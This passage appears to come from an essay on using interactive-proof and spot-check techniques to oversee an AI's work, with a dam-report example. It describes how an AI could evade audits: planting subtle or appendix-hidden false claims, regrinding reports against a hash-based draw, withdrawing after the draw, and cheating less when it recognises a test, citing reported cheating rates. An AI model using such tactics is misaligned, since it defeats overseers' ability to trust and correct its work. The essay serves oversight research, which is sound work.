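- A = (1, 2; 3, 4)
- B = (2, 0; 1, 2)
- The correct product is (4, 4; 10, 8).
- The AI claims C = (4, 4; 10, 9), so the last entry is wrong.

There are four possible choices of t:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Fails |
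| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Fails |

Two of the four columns expose the error. In general at least half of them do, whatever the size of the matrices and however few entries are wrong. Suppose D, the difference between the true product and C, has a nonzero entry in row j and column k. If only the k-th number in t changes from 0 to 1, the j-th entry of Dt changes by that nonzero amount, so it cannot be zero both times. At least one column in each such pair therefore exposes the error.

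In a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, a random check of one entry finds a single wrong entry with probability one in a million. One run of Freivalds' test finds it with probability at least one half. Twenty runs, each with a new random column, all miss it with probability below one in a million. In the sampling formula, the list now contains all possible columns t, and k/N is at least 1/2.

The test also takes less computation than redoing the work. Because t contains only zeros and ones, calculating Bt and Ct takes only additions, and the remaining step takes n² multiplications, or one million for n = 1,000. The ordinary way of multiplying the matrices takes n³, or a billion. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of November 2026 that no method can multiply matrices in a number of operations that grows more slowly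 than about n^2.25. The number of operations in the test grows only as n², so by that result the test will still take less computation for large matrices even if faster algorithms appear.

As in any spot check, the AI has to commit to C before it learns t. If it knew that t would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C.

An engineer could have a program test the matrix products in the dam's structural model this way. The test would find arithmetic mistakes, but it cannot show whether the model describes the dam correctly.

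### Probabilistically checkable proofs

A formal proof is even harder to spot-check than a report, because one wrong line in thousands of pages invalidates it. In *Probabilistically checkable proofs*, Sudan (2009) explains that random checks can still reveal errors if the author chooses the proof's format carefully.

In *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, Arora, Lund and colleagues showed that such a format exists for every claim in NP. The verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the claim's length and reads a constant number of bits of the proof. If the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts. If it is false, the verifier rejects every supposed proof with probability at least 1/2. This result is called the PCP theorem, after probabilistically checkable proofs.

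In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to several thousand pages. A computer can rewrite it in the new format without making it much longer. A reader who then checks 300 randomly chosen bits of it, about 40 characters of text, would accept an incorrect proof with probability only 2^−100.

Copying each line many times would not achieve this. A dishonest author could leave the copies out or make them disagree. Even honest copying doesn't help. If every claim in the dam report appears ten times, one false claim becomes ten among 10,000, the same share as before. The new format has to mix each piece of information into a large part of the document.

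Error-correcting codes can do this. A simple one encodes a string of bits as a table of all the sums that one can form from them, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Three bits have eight possible sums, including the empty one:

| Bits in the sum | None | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd, 3rd | 1st | 1st, 3rd | 1st, 2nd | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Table for 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

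The strings 101 and 111 differ in one bit, but their tables differ in four of the eight places. For longer strings too, changing any bits always changes half of the table.

The verifier first tests whether the table really consists of sums. It picks two sums at random and checks that their entries add up to the entry for the combined sum. Arora notes that the probability of failing this test is at least half the share of entries that would have to change to make the table valid. If 20% would have to change, the table fails at least 10% of the time. A table that almost always passes must therefore be close to a valid one, and the verifier can get around its few bad entries by calculating each sum it needs from two random ones.

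Next, the verifier checks whether the encoded bits satisfy the conditions for a correct proof. Suppose the conditions are 1,000 equations, each giving the required sum of some of the bits. The verifier picks a random subset of the equations and adds them. If even one of the original equations is false, the combined equation is false with probability 1/2, for the same reason as in Freivalds' test. The left side of the combined equation is a sum of bits, so the verifier can read it from the table instead of checking all 1,000 equations.

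Real proofs also need equations with products of bits, so the author supplies a second table for these. A more serious problem is that n bits have 2^n sums, so the tables quickly become too long to write down. The full theorem keeps the length of the proof polynomial by combining several codes, some of which use polynomials.

### Can prose spread its errors?

Nobody has found a similar format for ordinary arguments. Arora notes that the original proof must be written in a formal system because computers do not understand English. Language models have weakened that reason, but the construction still needs exact rules for which steps are valid. If a step depends on whether a risk to the valley is acceptable, no equation connects the answer to the rest of the document, so a wrong answer causes no errors elsewhere in it.

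An AI could translate part of a report into a formal proof. A program can then usually check every line, so a human judge gains little from a proof format that allows checking only a few bits. The judge's time is better spent checking whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two may not match, even when the theorem has been formally checked.

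Asking the AI for redundancy is a weaker substitute. An engineer might require it to derive the water load from rainfall records as well as from the height of the dam, and a false figure would then probably conflict with another. But there is no lower bound on how often such conflicts appear, and a capable AI may be able to make the false figures agree with one another.

The verifier can also accept only arguments in which rare errors do little harm. Chen and colleagues use this idea for computations that query human judgement. If changing a small fraction of the answers cannot change the result, the verifier can spot-check the answers, but if the result depends on every answer, it has to check them all.

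*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) applies a related condition to debates. One AI breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The argument must be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in these estimates do not change the conclusion much. Without stability, the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones. The paper defends this requirement by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims.

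This is a reasonable rule for fuzzy judgements, but it excludes many sound arguments. A conclusion about the strength of the dam's foundation may rest on 40 drill samples and still hold if two of them are wrong, whereas a single wrong step invalidates a calculation with 40 consecutive steps. If each step is correct with probability 99% and errors are independent, the calculation is correct only 67% of the time. The engineer can spot-check the drill samples, but has to verify the calculation in full or use a test like Freivalds'.

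### Spot checks as incentives

Spot checks can find errors in finished work. During training, they can also make errors less frequent, because the result of each check affects the reward, the score that the AI is trained to increase.

Suppose that a hidden error gains the AI an extra reward g, that the overseer finds it with probability p, and that the overseer then subtracts a penalty F. The expected benefit of the error is g − pF. Training discourages the error if

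pF > g

If the overseer checks 300 of 1,000 claims, p is 0.3 for one false claim, so the penalty must be more than 3.3 times the gain. If the overseer checks one page out of 300, the penalty must be more than 300 times the gain. So a spot check that would usually miss a rare error can still deter it if the penalty is large enough.

The effect of a penalty depends on whether it applies to each error or to the report as a whole. Suppose the penalty is 4g per report, however many errors the overseer finds. One false claim gains the AI g and carries an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4g = 1.2g, so the AI does better without it. Ten false claims gain 10g, and the overseer finds at least one with probability 97%, so the expected penalty is only 3.9g. The AI then does better with ten false claims than with none. A penalty of 4g for each false claim found avoids this, because the expected penalty grows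 in proportion to the gain.

### Who pays for the checking?

The overseer also has a reason to skip audits. If an audit costs c and an undetected error does harm h, auditing is worthwhile only if errors are frequent enough. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *It Takes Two* (2024), which studies the people who verify computations for a blockchain, proves that universal honesty cannot be an equilibrium if payment depends only on the verifiers' reports. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own behaviour. But if everyone works honestly, every check ends in "success", so a verifier who reports "success" without checking receives the same payment and saves the cost of the check.

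In the equilibrium of the simplest inspection game, both players randomize. The author makes errors with probability e = c/h, where c is the time an audit takes and h is the time an undetected error takes to repair. This leaves the overseer indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The overseer audits with probability p = g/F, where g is the author's gain from an error and F is the penalty if it is caught. This leaves the author indifferent between making errors and not making them. If an audit takes one hour and an undetected error takes 50 hours to repair, the error rate is 2%. A higher penalty does not lower this rate, but only lets the overseer audit less often.

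An overseer who commits to an audit rate in advance can do better. If a program selects work to audit at a rate slightly above g/F, and someone carries out every audit it selects, errors no longer bring a net gain on average. The overseer must keep auditing even when a long series of clean results makes it seem a waste of time.

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes paying the checkers instead. A small random group of challengers examines each solution. A challenger who reports a mistake plays a verification game against the solution's author, and the loser pays the winner a large penalty, so false alarms are expensive too. If nobody reports a mistake, each challenger receives a small reward. Challengers who did not check can also collect this reward, so the incentive to check must come from the chance of finding a mistake. That incentive disappears if mistakes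 become rare enough.

### When the penalty is bounded

Training rewards often lie in a fixed range, say from 0 to 1, so the overseer cannot choose an arbitrarily large penalty. Suppose that honest work earns r on average, that work with a hidden error earns R if the error goes unnoticed, and that the worst the overseer can do is to give no reward. The error does not pay if (1 − p)R < r, which means that

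p > 1 − r/R

If honest work earns 0.9 and the error raises this to 1, an audit probability above 10% is enough. If the task is difficult and honest work earns only 0.2, the audit probability has to be above 80%. If the AI cannot do the task and earns nothing for admitting it, it benefits from faking a result at any audit probability below 100%. Rewarding an honest admission of failure lowers the required probability, and this may take fewer resources than auditing more often.

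*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) shows how much an overseer, Arthur, can achieve with a bounded reward when the prover, Merlin, cares only about that reward. Arthur asks Merlin for a number, tests one random case, and pays him according to how well the number predicted the result.

Suppose that Arthur wants to know what share of a million residents approve of a warning plan. Merlin reports a share s. Arthur asks one random resident and records b = 1 for approval and b = 0 for rejection. Azar and Micali base the payment on Brier's scoring rule, which here simplifies to

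2 − 2(b − s)²

The payment always lies between 0 and 2. If the true share is t, Merlin's average payment is

2 − 2t(1 − t) − 2(s − t)²

Only the last term depends on what he reports, and he does best by setting s = t. If 62% of the residents approve, he can expect 1.529 if he reports 62% and 1.516 if he reports 70%.

Azar and Micali use the method to count the solutions of a logical formula. Merlin states the number, Arthur tries one set of random values for the variables, and the payment depends on whether they satisfy the formula. Merlin could use the same method to tell King Arthur how many peaceful seating plans there are, even if there are none. Such claims probably have no classical proof with a fixed number of random questions. Azar and Micali prove that single-message rational proofs cover everything in MA, and more unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

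In a rational proof, Arthur uses his single random test only to set Merlin's payment, not to verify the number Merlin sends. He believes the number because an all-powerful Merlin who wants money would have sent the right one. A rational proof therefore lacks soundness in the classical sense, and it fails if Merlin wants something else more than money.

The amount at stake can be extremely small. Suppose there are 10^250 seating plans, exactly one is peaceful, and Merlin reports none. His average payment falls by 2 × 10^−500. A mild dislike of one of the knights or the effort of counting would outweigh that loss. Arthur could multiply all payments by an enormous factor, but his budget is limited. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) keeps the payment between 0 and 1 and studies protocols in which a wrong answer lowers the provers' payment by a noticeable amount,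 called the utility gap. The gap matters for AI training because rewards are noisy, and a difference of 10^−500 would have no effect on what a model learns.

### Errors that nobody recognises

An audit can deter only errors that the auditor recognises. If the auditor selects a false claim with probability a and then recognises that it is false with probability d, then p = ad. Suppose the overseer audits 30% of claims and sets the penalty at 10g. For a careless error that the auditor notices 90% of the time, the expected penalty is 2.7g, which exceeds the gain of g. For a subtle error that the auditor notices 5% of the time, the expected penalty is only 0.15g, so the AI still gains 0.85g on average.

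The same audit therefore trains the AI to avoid careless errors but make subtle ones. Auditing every claim raises the expected penalty for the subtle error to 0.5g, which is still too low. If the auditor never notices an error, the AI receives the full reward for it whatever the audit rate or penalty. The sampling formula has the same limit, because k includes only false claims that the judge would recognise. After long training against one group of auditors, a clean sample may mean that errors have become rare, or that the remaining ones are of a kind those auditors cannot see. Better auditors, or tests with errors planted by the overseer, can help distinguish these cases, but having the same auditors check more claims cannot.

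## Secret, public and predictable checks

An engineer who checks random pages of an AI's dam report can let the AI see which pages are chosen, as long as it can no longer change the report. In other checks, the judge has to hide the result of a coin toss until the AI has answered, because an AI that saw the result could pass even if its claim were false.

### Telling two things apart

Suppose a dinner guest says that two red wines taste different, but the host can't tell them apart. The host goes into the kitchen, tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass, and asks the guest which wine it is. If both bottles contain the same wine, the guest can only guess. After 20 correct answers in a row, the host can be confident that the wines differ.

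Complexity theorists apply the same test to graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, even though each graph has six points, six lines and two lines at every point.

Suppose two contractors have mapped the dam's drainage pipes with different labels, and the AI claims that the maps show different networks. The University of Waterloo lecture notes describe a protocol that the engineer can use:

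1. The engineer tosses a coin to choose one of the two maps.
2. The engineer shuffles the labels of that map at random and draws a new map, which shows only the new labels and the connections between them.
3. The AI receives the new map and says which of the two originals it came from.
4. The engineer checks the answer against the coin.

If the networks differ, the new map matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful AI always gives the right answer. If they are the same, every new map is equally likely to come from either original. The new map then contains no information about the coin, so even an all-powerful AI is right only half the time. The chance that it is right in all 20 independent rounds is 2^−20, or about one in a million. The chance is the same if the engineer sends all 20 maps at once.

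The protocol fails if the AI sees the result of the coin flip, because it can repeat that result and pass every round. It also fails if the AI sees only the shuffle, because the AI can undo it, recover the original map with its original labels, and see which of the two maps it is. The engineer can reveal both the coin flip and the shuffle after the AI has answered, provided that the next round uses new ones.

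### Proving a negative

The claim that two networks are the same has a short certificate, namely the relabelling that turns one into the other. The claim that they differ means that no relabelling works, and with 30 points there are about 2.7 × 10^32 relabellings, too many to try one by one. Some pairs differ in an obvious way, such as in their number of lines, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every pair that differs. *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) pointed out that no efficient way of proving that two graphs are not isomorphic was known before interactive proofs. If AM equals NP, as most experts expect, short certificates for this claim exist, but knowing that they exist does not show how to write one.

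Twenty correct answers show the engineer that the networks differ but not where, because each answer only repeats the result of a coin toss the engineer already knew. To find out whether a drain is missing, the engineer still has to ask what the difference is.

The test is harder to use on prose. Suppose an AI claims that two contract clauses differ in meaning. A lawyer could secretly choose one, paraphrase it, and ask the AI which clause the paraphrase came from. But if the paraphrase keeps a telltale word or the order of the points, the AI can identify the source even if both clauses mean the same thing. The test is sound for graphs because shuffling the labels removes everything except the graph's structure, but nobody has a procedure that is sure to remove everything from a sentence except its meaning.

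### Replacing secret coins with public ones

Merlin can prove the graph test's claim without the secrecy the test seems to depend on, using another proof in which he sees all of Arthur's coins. *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) showed that any interactive proof with private coins can be turned into one with public coins, with two more rounds.

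The main idea is to count possible maps instead of recognising one. Take two networks of six points that have no symmetries, so that each has 6! = 720 different relabelled maps. In the private test, Arthur could send any of 1,440 maps if the networks differ, but only 720 if they are the same, because both then produce the same maps. Merlin can therefore prove that the networks differ by proving that there are more than 720 possible maps.

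Arthur cannot go through the whole set when the networks are large, but he can estimate its size with a random hash function, which assigns each possible map to one of a fixed number of boxes so that any two maps land independently of each other. Suppose there are 2,880 boxes. Arthur picks a hash function and a box at random and tells Merlin both. Merlin has to name a map in that box and show which relabelling of which network produces it.

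If the set has 1,440 maps, the chosen box has at least a 37.5% chance of containing one or more of them. If the set has only 720, the chance is at most 25%. Merlin can see the hash function and the box, but this does not help him if the box is empty. Lecture notes from Boston University use a similar gap, between 1/3 and 1/4. With that gap, Arthur repeats the test and accepts if Merlin succeeds in at least 7/24 of the attempts, the midpoint.

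Arthur can also widen the gap before he hashes by asking for a list of 40 maps instead of one. There are 1,440^40 possible lists if the networks differ and 720^40 if they are the same, so the first number is 2^40, or about a trillion, times the second. Suppose Arthur uses 1,440^40 / 2^20 boxes. If the networks differ, a box contains about a million lists on average, and the chosen box is empty with probability at most one in a million. If they are the same, the chosen box contains a list with probability at most one in a million. One public question about 40 maps is then about as reliable as 20 secret questions about single maps.

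The count needs correcting for symmetric networks, because some relabellings produce the same map. The ring of six points has only 60 different maps, and the pair of triangles has 10. Arthur therefore also asks Merlin to name a symmetry of the map. The ring has 12 symmetries and the pair of triangles has 72, so each network again contributes 720 possible answers.

Sudan and Oshman (2009) explain in *Lecture 15* how to extend the argument to other private-coin proofs. If Arthur tosses 100 coins, there are 2^100 possible results, and the chance that he accepts is the share of them for which Merlin convinces him. Merlin must prove that this share is large without choosing a separate answer for each result, because in the private-coin proof he saw only Arthur's question. He therefore proves that many questions each have a single answer that would satisfy Arthur for many of the coin results that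 lead to that question. Merlin announces how many coin results he is claiming for each such question, and Arthur uses hashing to check both this number and the number of questions.

The conversion does not depend on how Arthur's original check works internally, so it also works if the check uses human judgement as an oracle with fixed answers.

### The cost to an honest prover

In the private test, Merlin only has to recognise which network a map came from, while in the public version he has to find a map that falls into a particular box. Two networks of 30 points without symmetries have a combined total of about 5.3 × 10^32 maps. Unless the hash function offers a shortcut, a search at a billion maps a second could take more than 10^16 years. An AI that easily sees the difference between the networks could still be unable to prove it this way. The public version remains sound, but it loses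 completeness because an honest AI with limited computing power fails.

Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, proved that no conversion can avoid this loss of prover efficiency in every case if it treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes, meaning that it can run them but not look inside. Like most of modern cryptography, the result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hada, in *A Note on Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, extended the result to conversions that may also analyse the claim under test, but under a less standard assumption.

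In *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, Arnon and Rothblum study proofs in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. This setting is closer to AI oversight than one with an all-powerful Merlin, because the AI can do the work but the judge doesn't have time to repeat it. They show that Vadhan's limit applies to these proofs too. They also prove a rough converse, that if a certain kind of one-way function does not exist, nearly all such proofs can be converted without making the prover inefficient.

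Both negative results rely on protocols built for the purpose, which Arnon and Rothblum call "arguably contrived". The results do not show that any particular useful check needs secrecy, so Arnon and Rothblum also look for cases where the conversion keeps the prover efficient. One such case is a protocol whose prover can efficiently count the coin results that fit the conversation so far, although the converted protocol may need many more rounds. For example, if Arthur tosses only 20 coins, a computer can go through all of the roughly one million results. A judge may therefore be able to do without secrecy when making only a few secret choices, but perhaps not when drawing from an enormous number of possible questions.

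Secrecy matters more when the verifier is very weak. *Finite state verifiers with both private and public coins* (Gezer and Say, 2023) shows that when a verifier's memory does not grow with the length of the input, even a fixed number of private coins increases the power of a proof that otherwise uses public ones. Human judges can take notes and use computers, so their memory is not limited in this way. But Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem assumes that the verifier can carry out the hashing, which a judge without a computer could not do.

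Private coins are useful to an overseer because they can make the honest AI's task much easier, even though they do not let an all-powerful prover prove any more claims.

### When the coins may become public

A spot check needs less secrecy than the graph test because the AI has committed to its whole answer before the judge tosses any coins.

The table compares the chance that a false claim passes under different orders of moves. The spot check covers 300 of 1,000 claims, ten of which are false, and the engineer recognises every false claim among those checked.

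| Check | When the AI learns the coins | Chance that a cheat passes |
|---|---|---|
| Spot check | After it hands in the report | 2.8% |
| Spot check | Before it writes the report | 100% |
| Twenty shuffled maps | After it answers | One in a million |
| Twenty shuffled maps | Before it answers | 100% |
| Hashing with lists of 40 maps | Before it answers | At most one in a million |

In the hashing test, Merlin may see the coins before he answers because Arthur has chosen the number of boxes so that Merlin almost never has a valid answer if the claim is false. An ordinary spot check does not protect against false claims in this way if Merlin sees the coins first.

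Lu's formal model of AI agents uses the safer order. The random bits stay hidden until the agent has given its answer and supporting material and all other moves are complete. Only the final checker receives them.

A commitment has to cover everything the AI could use to change its answer. If the AI can still edit a shared file or add an explanation that redefines a disputed figure, it has not committed to the report. The engineer can keep a copy on a computer that the AI cannot write to and check only that copy. Restoring an AI to an earlier state can also provide commitment, but it needs different safeguards.

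The engineer also has to count any withdrawal after the draw as a failed check. Otherwise the AI could withdraw its report as soon as it sees the draw, claim to have found a mistake, and submit the same errors in a new version. Each draw has a 2.8% chance of missing all ten false claims, so over 25 attempts the chance that at least one draw misses them all is about one half.

Public draws have an advantage if other people need to trust the result. Suppose the AI must hand in the report by noon, and that evening's lottery numbers determine which pages the engineer checks. The AI cannot know the numbers in time, the engineer cannot choose convenient pages, and anyone can confirm later that the engineer checked the right ones. A secret draw gives outsiders no such assurance unless the engineer keeps a record and publishes it afterwards.

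### Human habits

People are bad at producing random sequences. In psychology experiments, volunteers asked to make up a series of coin tosses tend to switch between heads and tails too often and to avoid long runs.

Suppose the engineer makes up the coin tosses in the graph test and switches 60% of the time. A cheating AI that knows this habit guesses the first toss and then always predicts a switch. As long as it has not failed, it knows all the earlier tosses, because its answers matched them. The chance that it passes 20 rounds is

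0.5 × 0.6^19

which is about one in 33,000 instead of one in a million. The engineer can restore the original protection with 27 rounds. If the engineer switches 80% of the time, the chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in 140.

A habit like this does limited damage if the engineer knows a bound on how predictable the choices are, but it can do more damage in a spot check. An engineer who picks pages by hand may never open the appendices because they look dull or because pages from the middle seem more random. The check then cannot find an error in the appendices, however many pages the engineer reads from the other chapters.

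During training, an AI can adapt to an overseer's checking habits. Suppose each false claim earns the AI a reward of g, with a penalty of 4g if the overseer finds it. If the overseer checks half of the claims in the main text but only 5% of those in the appendices, the expected penalty per false claim is 2g in the main text and 0.2g in the appendices. Over thousands of episodes, training therefore discourages false claims in the main text and encourages them in the appendices.

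Judges can avoid most of this problem by letting a program draw the pages. The program can still draw important claims more often. Even if the AI learns the odds, the overseer knows how often the least-checked claim comes up and can set the penalty accordingly. The judge must examine whatever the program selects. Skipping tedious pages or drawing again until an interesting one comes up would let the judge's habits affect the checks again.

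The program needs a source of randomness that the AI cannot reproduce. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, such as the time on the computer's clock. An AI that guesses this value and runs the same program can predict the draw.

### Coins from a public hash function

Cryptographers often want a proof that a reader can check later without talking to the prover. The Fiat–Shamir transform produces one by replacing Arthur's coins in a public-coin proof with the output of a public hash function, which turns any file into a short string that looks random. Unlike the hash function in Goldwasser and Sipser's proof, this one is fixed in advance. Merlin writes his first message, applies the function to it, treats the result as Arthur's question, and continues in the same way. If he changes the message, the question changes too. The transform cannot replace the secret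 coins of the graph test, because Merlin calculates the questions himself.

If an engineer uses a hash of the finished report to select pages for checking, the AI can calculate the hash before it hands the report in and revise the report until the selected pages contain no false claims. If a draw misses all ten false claims with probability 2.8%, the AI needs about 36 versions on average, which might differ only in their punctuation. Even a chance of one in a million gives little protection, because a computer can try a million versions quickly. The method therefore suits only proofs in which a cheat's chance on each attempt is so small that no feasible number of attempts would make success likely.

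Using a known function in place of coins has a further problem. Cryptographers can prove that the Fiat–Shamir transform is sound if the hash function behaves like a random function, but any real hash function is a specific program. Researchers had known for years that the transform could fail for protocols designed to make it fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that it also fails for a standard protocol used in practice to verify computations. For any hash function, they can construct a computation for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false result.

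The interactive version of that protocol is still sound, because real coin flips do not depend on the computation. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the computations are still highly contrived. This is less reassuring if an untrusted AI writes both the program and the proof, since it could choose the computation to suit the hash function. An overseer can avoid the problem by using fresh random numbers after the AI has committed to both.

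### Recognising a test

Random draws hide which part of the work the judge will check, but the AI may still recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated.

Some evidence suggests that this can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post describes the work as tentative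 research done in a couple of days, and the large change comes from one task and an unusually direct hint.

An AI that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass every test and still cheat in its ordinary work. Adding more random choices within the test does not help, because the AI can still tell that it is a test. The overseer can instead check a random sample of ordinary work, drawn after the AI has finished it. Nothing in a task can then reveal to the AI, while it is working, whether the overseer will check it. This protection covers only the work that might be drawn. If the overseer audits during training but stops when the AI goes into service, an AI that recognises that training is over can cheat without being checked.

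Checking finished work also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as opening the dam's floodgates. The overseer has to check those before they happen, when the AI may notice the check and adapt to it.

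## Follow-up questions to a single AI

A few random checks of finished work will probably miss a single error. If the judge can ask follow-up questions, the AI can instead replace its large claim with successively smaller ones until the judge can check what remains directly. The sum-check protocol, used in the proof that IP = PSPACE, does this for claims about totals.

Suppose the dam has 100 floodgates, and the engineer has a formula for whether the valley would flood in a storm, given which gates are jammed. There are 2^100 combinations of working and jammed gates, about 10^30, so the engineer can evaluate the formula for some of them but not all. The AI says how many combinations cause a flood. If it says that none do, its claim has no known kind of short certificate, just as the claim that no seating plan exists has none.

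### The sum-check protocol

An example with two floodgates shows how the protocol works. Let x be 1 if the first gate jams and 0 if it works, and define y the same way for the second gate. Suppose the valley floods if at least one gate jams, so three of the four combinations of x and y cause a flood.

The engineer first turns the formula into a polynomial by replacing "a and b" with ab, "not a" with 1 − a, and "a or b" with a + b − ab. The formula "x or y" becomes

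g(x, y) = x + y − xy

This is 1 for each combination that causes a flood and 0 for the one that does not, so its four values add up to the number of floods.

All calculations are modulo 13, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 13. For example, 5 + 9 = 1. The modulus must be prime, and it must be larger than any possible total, because otherwise a total of 13 would look the same as 0.

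The protocol has five steps:

1. The AI states the total.
2. The AI sends a polynomial in x alone, which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The engineer checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the total.
3. The engineer draws a random number r from 0 to 12 and sends it to the AI. The value of the AI's polynomial at r becomes the new claim, which is about g(r, 0) + g(r, 1).
4. The AI sends a polynomial in y alone, which should equal g(r, y). The engineer checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to the new claim.
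5. The engineer draws a second random number s, calculates g(r, s) from the formula, and compares it with the value of the AI's second polynomial at s.

The table follows an honest AI and a lying one when the engineer draws r = 5 and s = 7.

| | Honest AI | Lying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 3 | 2 |
| Polynomial in x | 1 + x | 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| New claim, from its value at 5 | 6 | 1 |
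| Polynomial in y | 5 + 9y | 5 + 4y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 9 = 1 |
| Last claim, from its value at 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Engineer's own value of g(5, 7) | 3 | 3 |

The lying AI cannot send the correct polynomial 1 + x, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 instead of 2. It sends the constant 1 instead, which agrees with 1 + x only at x = 0. When the engineer draws 5, the AI has to defend the false claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 1, when it is really 6. Its second polynomial agrees with the correct one only at y = 0, so drawing 7 leaves it with the false claim that g(5, 7) is 7. The engineer calculates g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, which equals 3 modulo 13, and rejects the claim.

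This lie survives only if at least one of the two draws is 0. The probability is 1/13 + (12/13)(1/13), or about 15%.

In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so each draw turns a false claim into a true one with probability at most d/p, where p is the prime. With m variables, each of degree at most d, a false total passes with probability at most

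md/p

For the example with two gates, the bound is 2/13.

Suppose there are 100 floodgates and each appears at most three times in the formula, so the degree in each variable is at most 3. If the engineer calculates modulo the prime 2^127 − 1, a false total passes with probability at most 300/2^127, or about 2 × 10^−36. In each of the 100 rounds, the AI sends four coefficients and the engineer sends one random number. Together, the messages contain 500 numbers of up to 39 digits each, or about seven pages. At the end, the engineer evaluates the formula at a single point.

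Shamir's theorem also covers claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every". In the arithmetic version, "for every" becomes the product of the values at 0 and 1, which can double the polynomial's degree each time. Extra rounds keep the degree low by replacing powers such as x² with x, which has the same values at 0 and 1.

### Which ingredient exposes the lie

Follow-up questions alone do not expose the lie. If the engineer always chose 0, the lying AI in the table would pass, because its first polynomial has the correct value at 0 and it could answer truthfully from then on.

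Random follow-up questions are not enough either, if they are only about real combinations of gates. Suppose that exactly one of the 2^100 combinations causes a flood and the AI says that none do. The engineer asks how many combinations cause a flood with the first gate working and how many with it jammed. The AI answers "none" to both, and only one answer is false. The engineer tosses a coin to choose one of the two cases, then asks the same about the second gate, and so on. After 100 questions one combination is left, and it is the dangerous one with probability 2^−100. Checking one random combination would have given the engineer the same chance of finding it.

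| Check for a single hidden flood among 2^100 combinations | Chance of exposing the lie |
|---|---|
| One random combination | 2^−100 |
| 100 random follow-up questions about real combinations | 2^−100 |
| Sum-check with numbers the AI can predict | None |
| Sum-check with random numbers | More than 1 − 2 × 10^−36 |

Sum-check works because the polynomial extends the formula to numbers that do not describe any real gate. A false claim about one combination makes the polynomial wrong at almost every one of these numbers, so a random follow-up almost always leads to another false claim. The AI can see each random number as soon as it has sent its polynomial, but not before. (In debate, an opposing AI that knows where the lie is can choose the false branch each time, so the judge needs no polynomial.)

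An interview in ordinary language lacks this structure, so the sum-check bound doesn't apply to it. The interview may still help the engineer, and experiments on consultancy can test whether it does.

### The objection from human judgement

In the last step of the example, the engineer calculated g(5, 7), although no gate can be in state 5 or 7. This was possible because addition and multiplication work for any numbers. Now suppose a person has to judge whether the consequences of each combination would be acceptable. People can do this for the four real combinations, but nobody can say what they would think of a gate in state 5.

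The engineer could try to define the missing answer with a polynomial that fits the four real ones. But its value at (5, 7) is a weighted sum of all four judgements:

| Combination | Weight at (5, 7), modulo 13 |
|---|---|
| Both gates work | (1 − 5)(1 − 7) = 11 |
| Only the second jams | (1 − 5) · 7 = 11 |
| Only the first jams | 5 · (1 − 7) = 9 |
| Both jam | 5 · 7 = 9 |

No weight is zero, so the engineer needs every judgement to calculate the value. With 100 gates, that would take 2^100 judgements. The engineer can't ask the AI for the value either, because the engineer needs it to check the AI's last claim.

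The main objection to using sum-check in AI oversight is that the protocol needs the whole task in polynomial form. On this view, human judgement is an oracle, so nobody can write it down as a formula and extend it to numbers that mean nothing to people.

These two premises don't rule out a cleverer single-prover protocol that doesn't need polynomials. The third premise is that no such protocol works for every oracle. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1997) proves that if coin tosses determine each of the oracle's answers, IP differs from PSPACE with probability 1. It also proves that, with the same probability, some coNP claims have no interactive proof, and the claim that something contains no flaw is a coNP claim.

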